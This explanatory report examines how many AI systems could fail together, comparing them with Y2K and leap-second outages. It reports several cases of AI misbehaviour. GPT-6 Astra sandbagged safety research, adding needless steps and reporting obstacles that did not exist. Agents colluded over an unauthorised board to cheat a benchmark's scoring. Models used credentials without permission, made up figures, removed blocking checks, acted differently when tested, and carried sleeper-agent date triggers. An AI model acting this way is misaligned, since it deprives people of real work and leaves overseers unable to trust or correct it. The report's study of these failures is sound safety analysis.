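Many AI systems read news and web pages as they work, so a single event or text could lead them all to make the same mistake within minutes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests for similar shared errors, using 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be too confident or too doubtful about the same events. The exact figures are uncertain because some of the answers may have been in the models'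 training data.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. The paper compares the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of shares. The crash is a useful precedent for many automated systems reacting to the same prices, but it was also partly a cascade, because each program's trades changed the prices the others were reacting to.

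*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents from different firms may settle on similar strategies without collaborating, because their models learned from overlapping data. The simulation gives this argument some support, but real markets include human traders, regulations and strategies that adapt. The idea that someone could plant a web page that misleads many companies' agents on the same day is also conjecture. A page that fooled one copy of a model would probably fool others, but only if they read it.

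### The date as a trigger

A language model has no built-in clock. It usually gets the date from its instructions or a tool, so a new year can affect many systems at once only if their owners supply the date.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a date can trigger hidden behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how they trained models to be helpful during testing but to behave harmfully in certain contexts, such as when the instructions gave a particular year. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive standard safety training. Some of that training taught models to recognise their trigger more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better.

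Detection methods have improved since then. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to produce a fixed response to a hidden trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

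An investigator may also find clues without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was a text tag containing the word "deployment". The method produced phrases with a similar meaning, but none set off the behaviour. If the trigger were based on the year, a similar clue might at least lead testers to try other dates.

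In all these experiments, researchers added the hidden behaviour on purpose. The experiments show that a year can trigger a change in a language model's behaviour, but they give no evidence that ordinary training would produce such a trigger by accident.

AI agents could also write software with a more familiar kind of date fault. Different agents made the same mistake about circles, so they might also make the same mistake about leap days. Programs from many companies could then fail together on 29 February 2028, even if no AI model was running. This is conjecture too, because Ron and colleagues did not test date calculations.

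### Agents that send each other messages

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Because they were in contact with one another, this was not a case of many AI systems failing independently at the same time.

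Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the others. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept it.

The incident was closer to a cascade than to the smelter failure, because one agent could send its discovery to the others in a message. Closing the board would have blocked those messages. The agents' joint action is therefore not evidence that AI systems with no contact would fail together.

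The agents may also have shared a tendency to cheat, which would be a common cause. Researchers could test this by running the same agents without the board and counting how many found the cheat on their own.

### One AI system checking another

Shared errors matter a great deal when one AI system reviews another's work. Suppose that an AI checker examines changes to a program and a second one reviews every change that the first approves. Each would miss 8% of the harmful changes on its own, so Q is 0.08. The beta-factor formula applies to two checkers as well. If they use different leading models and 55% of their misses come from a shared cause (β = 0.55), it gives

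((1−β)Q)² + βQ = (0.45 × 0.08)² + 0.55 × 0.08 ≈ 0.045

so both checkers miss about 45 of every 1,000 harmful changes.

| Second checker | β | Harmful changes missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| Same model | 0.7 | 57 |
| Different leading model | 0.55 | 45 |
| Model with mostly different errors | 0.1 | 13 |
| Fully independent checker | 0 | 6 |

These inputs are illustrative. The value of β for the same model is close to the error correlation of 0.68 in the prediction market, and the value for different leading models is close to the correlation of 0.56 among the three leading models. But those studies used different tasks and different models, and a correlation is only roughly equivalent to β.

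With these numbers, using a different company's model for the second check reduces the misses from 57 to 45. This is a much smaller improvement than a manager would expect if they assumed that the two models fail independently. A less similar model might help more. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. But the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, so one used as a second checker would probably also reject a lot of good work.

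A model can miss errors when it reviews another model's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave overly high scores to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. The grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The formula also uses an average β, which can hide the worst cases. If an attacker finds a harmful change that both models miss, β is effectively 1 for that change, and the second checker adds no protection.

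### What keeps AI failures apart

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can respond differently to the same request. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such pattern when the model answered each question independently. The pattern appeared when the questions shared worked examples in the instructions or a random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. Companies that copy each other's settings could therefore introduce a common cause of failure without realising it.

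Randomness helps less if a trigger persists. Suppose a new web page causes a model to make a serious mistake 30% of the time it reads the page. If 10,000 systems each read it once, about 3,000 will fail. If each reads it ten times in a day, about 97% will fail at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), though at different times.

Different instructions can also make agents less likely to fail together. For example, one company may tell its agent to ask before spending money, while another lets its agent go ahead. It is uncertain whether this helps with errors of judgement, because Kohli's panel was still worth only about two independent judges when he changed the wording of the instructions or the amount of randomness.

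Companies also adopt new models at different times. If an update causes trouble soon after installation, the first users can warn the rest, as OpenAI's users did within days. Staggered adoption offers less protection when a date or a news event triggers the fault, because the trigger can affect every version that has it.

Human review can stop a mistake before it does harm, particularly if someone has to approve each payment or deletion. Reviewers can also notice problems that measurements miss, as OpenAI's expert testers did. They are less likely to catch wrong answers that look normal, like the PathLAN risk estimates, and they may be overwhelmed if thousands of systems need attention on the same day.

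The coding experiment also suggests that combining different systems can reduce failures despite their shared errors. Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three programs and used each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Voting explains only part of that last figure. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on their own, so about 60% of the groups of three contained at least two of these programs and always had a correct majority. The benefit of voting was clearer for the worst programs. One failed on 10,469 inputs by itself, but no group failed on more than 419.

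## What the cases have in common and which lessons carry over to AI

A precedent is useful for AI only if the conditions that mattered then also hold now. The table compares the main failures and repair campaigns on those conditions, including whether anyone worked against the repair.

| Case | Who shared the fault | Trigger | Known beforehand | Could a test reveal it? | Opponents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
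| Tiwai Point smelter, 1996 | 660 controllers and a sister plant | Midnight on day 366 | Date | Yes | None | Under a day, too slow for five cells |
| Year 2000 | Organisations everywhere | Dates in 2000, often at midnight on 1 January | Date, fault and repair | Usually | None | Mostly hours or days, but almost five months for PathLAN |
| Linux leap second, 2012 | Servers worldwide | One particular second | Date | Only with realistic programs running | None | Hours |
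| Cloudflare leap second, 2017 | One company's data centres | One particular second | Date | Only under heavy traffic | None | Under seven hours |
| Azure leap day, 2012 | Clusters worldwide | 00:00 UTC on 29 February | Date | Yes | None | About 13 hours for most clusters |
| Ericsson certificate, 2018 | Phone operators in several countries | 04:30 GMT on 6 December | Nothing, as far as the operators knew | Yes | None | 4 to 23 hours |
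| New York GPS receivers, 2019 | Sites across one network | The official rollover | Date and repair, but not in the department responsible | Yes | None | 11 days |
| Telstra, 2026 | One card, whose wrong date spread | A restart after the card's own rollover | Fault and repair | Yes, with a restart | None | Over four hours to isolate the server |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Arrival of an update | Nothing | Yes, on a single machine | None | About ten days for 99% |
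| Secure Boot, 2026 | Windows PCs | Expiry dates, with gradual effects | Date, fault and repair | Not by moving the clock | Attackers | Late PCs can still update |
| Flaws found by AI, 2026 | Users of common software | An attack at any time | Each flaw only once someone finds it | Partly | Attackers | Varies by flaw |
| 32-bit clocks, 2038 | Many programs and devices | One particular second, or a wrong clock | Date, fault and often the repair | Usually | Attackers who fake the time | Not yet known |

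### Patterns and exceptions

Owners often knew the date in advance but did not know that their systems had a fault. The leap days and leap seconds that stopped the smelter, Azure and Cloudflare were published in advance, but the owners had not found the code that would mishandle them. The Ericsson certificate is the weakest fit for this pattern, because the phone operators did not know its expiry date either.

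In several cases, owners had not installed a repair that was already available, such as the firmware that New York's receivers and Telstra's timing card needed. Secure Boot is the clearest exception, because Microsoft could install the new certificates on most PCs without waiting for their owners to act.

Automatic protection also made some failures worse. Azure's controllers moved working virtual machines to servers where they then failed, and Ericsson's switches kept restarting. The smelter fits this pattern least well, because its computers stopped and the staff took over.

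Most suspected triggers for AI failures have no published date. In that respect they are more like the CrowdStrike update than Y2K, the case people usually cite.

### The year 2000 as a success to repeat

The most direct argument for copying the year 2000 campaign is *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk. Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The post's author, who works on software maintenance tools, accepts Thomas's view that the repairs prevented serious harm. By contrast, the author grades the world's response to COVID-19 "a solid F", and hopes that the effort to align very capable AI will go more like the repairs.

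The post suggests several reasons for the difference. Nobody was working against the programmers, and a bank that had finished its repairs did not then face a new variant of the fault. The work also had a definite end. Above all, owners could change the date on a system and see what would happen if nobody repaired it. One commenter thought this must have been the decisive factor, because decisions are much easier when people can easily check the consequences of doing nothing.

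Another commenter pointed out that companies had about three years to budget for a single round of Y2K repairs, whereas governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to adopt measures with no clear end. The commenter grouped Y2K with acid rain and the ozone layer as problems that companies could solve with a one-time investment over several years.

Many ordinary people also needed Y2K upgrades, which weakens the explanation that the repairs were easier because only specialists had to act. In June 1998, for example, the building company Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings that heating, ventilation and alarms might fail.

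These explanations are convincing, but they make the precedent less encouraging for AI. AI developers do face attackers, and a company that repairs one model may replace it within months. In a short blog post, *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) adds that programmers in the 1990s knew how to fix a date field, but nobody has an equivalent fix for alignment. Bryan also notes that a senator could understand a computer reading 2000 as 1900. Today's faults are harder to explain to the people who would have to pay for the repairs.

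The argument applies better to the narrower problem of a model's announced retirement. Customers need to make that change only once, and they have most of the other advantages the post describes.

### The year 2000 as a false alarm

The psychologist Steven Pinker draws the opposite lesson. In an essay for The Globe and Mail, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he treats the year 2000 scare as an example of "techno-apocalyptic delusions". He compares the programmers who took credit for preventing disaster to a man selling elephant repellent, since many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no problems either. In his view, very few programs both contained the fault and did much arithmetic with the current date.

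Pinker then calls the fear that AI will annihilate humanity a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people associate the two only because evolution combined them in humans. He also finds it implausible that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it, or that such an AI would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

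He thinks false alarms are themselves harmful. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off a nuclear arms race. People also have limited attention for real dangers such as climate change, and those who expect doom may stop trying to prevent it.

Pinker's account of the year 2000 has the same weakness as other arguments based on unprepared countries, because those countries had borrowed repairs and test results from elsewhere. He is probably right about most embedded chips, but payroll and insurance programs did calculate with dates, and the PathLAN error harmed patients.

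Even a completely false alarm in 2000 would be weak evidence about AI. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how weak. If f out of n earlier warnings were false, it estimates the chance that the next one is false as

(f + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no past cases, the estimated chance that a warning is a false alarm is one half. Counting the year 2000 as a false alarm raises it to two thirds. Adding the ozone hole, which Pinker lists among the global problems that people have dealt with, brings it back to one half. The result depends mainly on which cases the writer chooses, and Pinker concedes that one panic does not make every warning false.

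Other writers use the comparison for different purposes. Noll's *Do I Worry about AI?* (2026) lists the "Y2K crisis" among earlier developments that were supposed to change everything. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan also considers the Y2K fear false but thinks AI is a genuine danger. Pinker and the LessWrong author are mainly concerned with very powerful AI escaping human control. Many ordinary AI products failing on the same day is a more modest danger, and people could prepare for it whether or not they accept Pinker's conclusion.

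### Making an inventory

Y2K repair teams in the 1990s began by listing their systems. A company that uses AI can likewise list its products, the model and version behind each, and the supplier that runs it. It may then discover that its customer service, its fraud checks and the backup for both all depend on the same model.

The US Air Force found that such a list was harder to make than expected. The National Research Council's *Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue* (2007) reports that no single unit "owned" the year 2000 problem, and that attempts to divide it into separate parts mostly failed. Dependencies between units were the biggest obstacle. The Air Force also ran the work through temporary offices with temporary money, which left no permanent office to maintain the policies it had developed. An AI inventory would go out of date faster, because suppliers often change models.

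A more basic difficulty is that the inventory shows which models a company uses but not where their faults are. A team in 1998 could search its programs for date fields, but no search finds the part of a model that will fail next year. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so two entries that look independent may fail together. The inventory is still useful for planning for outages and model retirements, because then a company needs to know only which of its services would stop at the same time.

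### Testing by simulating the trigger

Moving a clock forward worked well as a test because engineers knew the trigger, could reproduce it at will, and could rely on the computer to handle dates the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

Testing a system under a future date carries over directly to some AI faults. For example, a tester can tell a language model that the year is 2028 and compare its work with what it does under today's date. Programs written by AI agents need the usual clock test, since they may contain the same leap-day errors as other software.

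For other faults, nobody knows which condition to simulate. OpenAI discovered such a fault by accident in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers who gave Astra safety research to do noticed that it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company's monitoring had not flagged this as misalignment.

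The researchers then built a test much like changing a system's clock to look for date bugs. They gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed only whether the description presented the work as safety research or capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence the model had done this strategically, and that it might simply have found the safety tasks dubious. The test was straightforward once the researchers suspected the trigger, but they came to suspect it only through real use.

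Without such a clue, testers have to sample many situations and hope to include the right one. If a trigger occurs in one request in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 random tests include it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or less than 10%. A service that handles ten million requests a day would meet the same trigger about 100 times a day.

### When a model recognises the test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, unlike a payroll program whose clock testers have deliberately set wrong. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025, in which researchers showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using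 tools. The models also labeled too many of the transcripts as tests.

A model can distinguish test prompts from real ones without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction in six models, using a simple classifier that read their internal activity. At each model's best layer, the classifier would rank a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

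More realistic tests help, but only for a while. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that, among small models, the larger ones rely less on the format of a prompt and more on reasoning about the situation. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The company's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

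A model's recognition that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's model showed awareness of a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well in those cases. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, misbehaviour increased in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. The system card of a later Claude model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that the same kind of experiment led to "moderate increases" in misbehaviour.

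By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The two results are compatible if what a model recognises matters more than what it says. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, gives some reason for caution about all such results because it concludes that different benchmarks measure different kinds of awareness.

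The most useful comparison with real use comes from OpenAI, where Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming sessions. The figures below are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap in success between real use and the test | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, higher in real use |
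| Models' reasoning mentioned a test, during the test | 57.0% to 83.7% of cases |
| Models' reasoning mentioned a test, in real use | 4.6% to 23.5% of cases |
| Success when the model guessed the test's purpose correctly | 61.3% |
| Success when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |

The models behaved worse in the test than in the real cases. The last two rows suggest why, since a model that expects planted malicious instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one. The real cases only roughly matched the test, and six models are a small sample. Even so, a tester who assumed that models always behave better when observed would have corrected the results in the wrong direction.

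Awareness can also distort comparisons over time. Let r be the fraction of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and b its rate in the others and in real use. The test then measures

r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a is 1% and b is 10%. If a new version recognises 80% of the tests instead of 20%, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, although the model behaves no better in real use. If a is higher than b, as in OpenAI's study, the new version appears worse.

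Developers have partial remedies. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them, with another model imitating the responses of tools. Inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested. The company also uses AI auditors that keep adjusting a task to provoke misbehaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

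Testing is still valuable because it finds real faults, and in OpenAI's study the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use. But passing a test is weaker evidence for an AI model than it was for a factory controller in 1999. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's admission that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. This also weakens Pinker's argument that engineers would test an AI before giving it control, since they could test it carefully and still get the wrong answer.

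### Auditors and deadlines

Auditors and Visa could force organisations to act before 2000 because they knew what to ask for. BSI had published its rules, and the date was the same for everyone.

AI auditors have no agreed standard for judging whether a model is free of hidden faults. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. The refusal was reasonable, but it would pressure a developer only if the release depended on the auditor's approval.

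AI risk has no fixed date either, and Bryan complains that it is always "five years away". A developer can create a deadline by making each release conditional on a review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before customers get it. This gives staff a reason to finish the safety work, because the release waits for it. But OpenAI sets the standard and judges its own evidence, much like the companies that reported their own readiness in 1999.

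Auditors could be more useful if they checked how customers have prepared for an AI model to fail. They can ask a bank for its inventory of the AI it uses and watch its staff run a day's work without the model, but they cannot certify that the model will never fail.

### Sharing faults and fixes

Organizations that started their Y2K repairs late saved money because others had already found the dangerous equipment and written the patches. AI companies have begun to share some information of this kind. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the financial figures it was searching for, and made them up. Other developers can now check whether their models behave the same way.

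A fix is harder to reuse across AI models than a description of the fault. The rule that 00 means 2000 worked in any payroll program, but a change to one model's training may not help a model trained differently. Publishing a test can also make it less useful for AI models, though it did not have this effect on clock tests. The strongest models in the 2025 study recognised some well-known benchmarks by name. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing a description of the fault and sharing the exact test privately.

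The law may discourage some cooperation, as it did before the disclosure act of 1998. Engadget reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress whether an industry-wide agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to delay their products raises a more serious antitrust question than sharing test results does.

### Staggering changes

Staggered rollout is one of the easiest lessons to apply to AI. A supplier can give a new model to 1% of its customers first, and a large customer can switch one department before the others. Choosing between speed and staging is also easier than it is for security fixes, because most new models are not urgent.

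Staged release depends on the first users noticing the fault. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the trial was misleading. A fault triggered only by a news event or a certain kind of request could pass through every stage undetected, as Ericsson's certificate did at SoftBank. Suppliers therefore need to check for specific changes in behaviour during a trial and keep the old version available for some time afterwards.

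Keeping systems permanently different gives protection that a rollout cannot. The National Research Council suggests that an organisation adopt common procedures but let each site adapt them, because complete uniformity is itself a risk. For AI, two hospitals in one group could use different models for the same work. The group would pay more for support, and errors common to both models would still affect both hospitals.

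### Keeping manual fallbacks

At Tiwai Point, staff who knew how to run the cells by hand saved all but five of the 660. Organisations that automate work with AI may soon have no staff who can do that work without it.

The National Research Council describes an airline that introduced an expert system, an early form of AI, to guide aircraft maintenance. Mechanical problems increased, apparently because staff relied on the system and used their own experience less. Quality recovered when the airline changed the software to give information instead of decisions, and only if staff asked. The example is old, but it suggests that a fallback depends on how people use the system day to day.

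There may also be too few staff. Suppose an insurer's AI system handles 2,000 claims a day and its remaining staff can process 100 by hand. A three-day outage leaves 5,700 claims waiting. If the restored system can handle 10% more than its normal load, it needs about four weeks to clear the backlog. The insurer cannot plan to do everything by hand, but it can decide beforehand how to choose the 100 most urgent claims each day and have staff process a few claims by hand each week to stay in practice.

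### Removing the shared trigger

Timekeepers are ending leap seconds by changing a rule, but few of the events that could make many AI systems fail at once depend on a rule that someone could change. Nobody can abolish surprising news or misleading web pages, and an AI product that could not read them would often be useless.

Suppliers control some of the triggers. They choose when to retire a model, and could move customers to its replacement in several groups instead of all at once. Running the old model for longer costs money, but it gives suppliers time to learn from the first group. Suppliers can also cut a model off from a dangerous input. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. That is practical during training, but many customers want an agent because it can use the internet.

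### Repairing a fleet of AI models

When a fault appears, the repair depends on where the model runs. Most commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on the supplier's computers and customers use them over the internet. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run a copy.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
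| Who can change it | The supplier | Each owner |
| How fast a repair can reach everyone | Hours or days | Possibly never |
| What a bad update does | Can affect every customer at once | Affects only owners who install it |
| What happens if the supplier has an outage | The product stops | The copy keeps working |

The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. People with copies may have changed them, built them into products or passed them on. Like the merchants in 2000 who had not installed a free update, they could still be running the faulty version, but in this case the developer may not have a list of who they are.

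Hosting makes a fix easy to deliver, but the supplier still needs to have one. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, it could return to an earlier version. A rollback also restores whatever faults the earlier version had, which can include a milder form of the same fault. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, alleges that GPT-4o contributed to delusions and suicides even after the rollback. Its author says it was written angrily in an afternoon, so the allegation needs better support.

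Retraining may reduce a fault without removing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). Covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained.

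Programmers could check a repaired payroll program by running it with the date set to 2000. No check for deception is as clear, and the companies could not be sure how much of the improvement was real. After the training, o3 mentioned being in a test 4.5% of the time, up from 2.3%. If every additional mention had prevented a covert action, that would explain at most 2.2 percentage points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so awareness of being tested could explain more of the fall.

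If a supplier has no repair it trusts, it can restrict the model or stop using it. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of an experimental model that worked on long tasks without supervision. It added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. OpenAI says better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but objects to the remedy. He argues that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if its model tends to get around restrictions and it patches each incident as it appears.

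His objection is strongest if the incidents have one underlying cause, because the next incident may then not resemble any of the tests. Better monitoring would still help, since staff could stop some actions even without understanding the cause. But monitoring only protects systems where the supplier can watch the model, not downloaded copies running elsewhere.

By November 2026 OpenAI had also paused some training and held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions cost the company money and delayed its work, but customers did not yet depend on either model. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would stop their products on the same day, so the repair would cause a synchronized failure. When Microsoft suspended Azure's management functions in 2012, it did not have to stop applications that were already running.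 A supplier that switches off an AI model can keep its customers' products running only if it has an older version ready and the customers have already tested their products with it.
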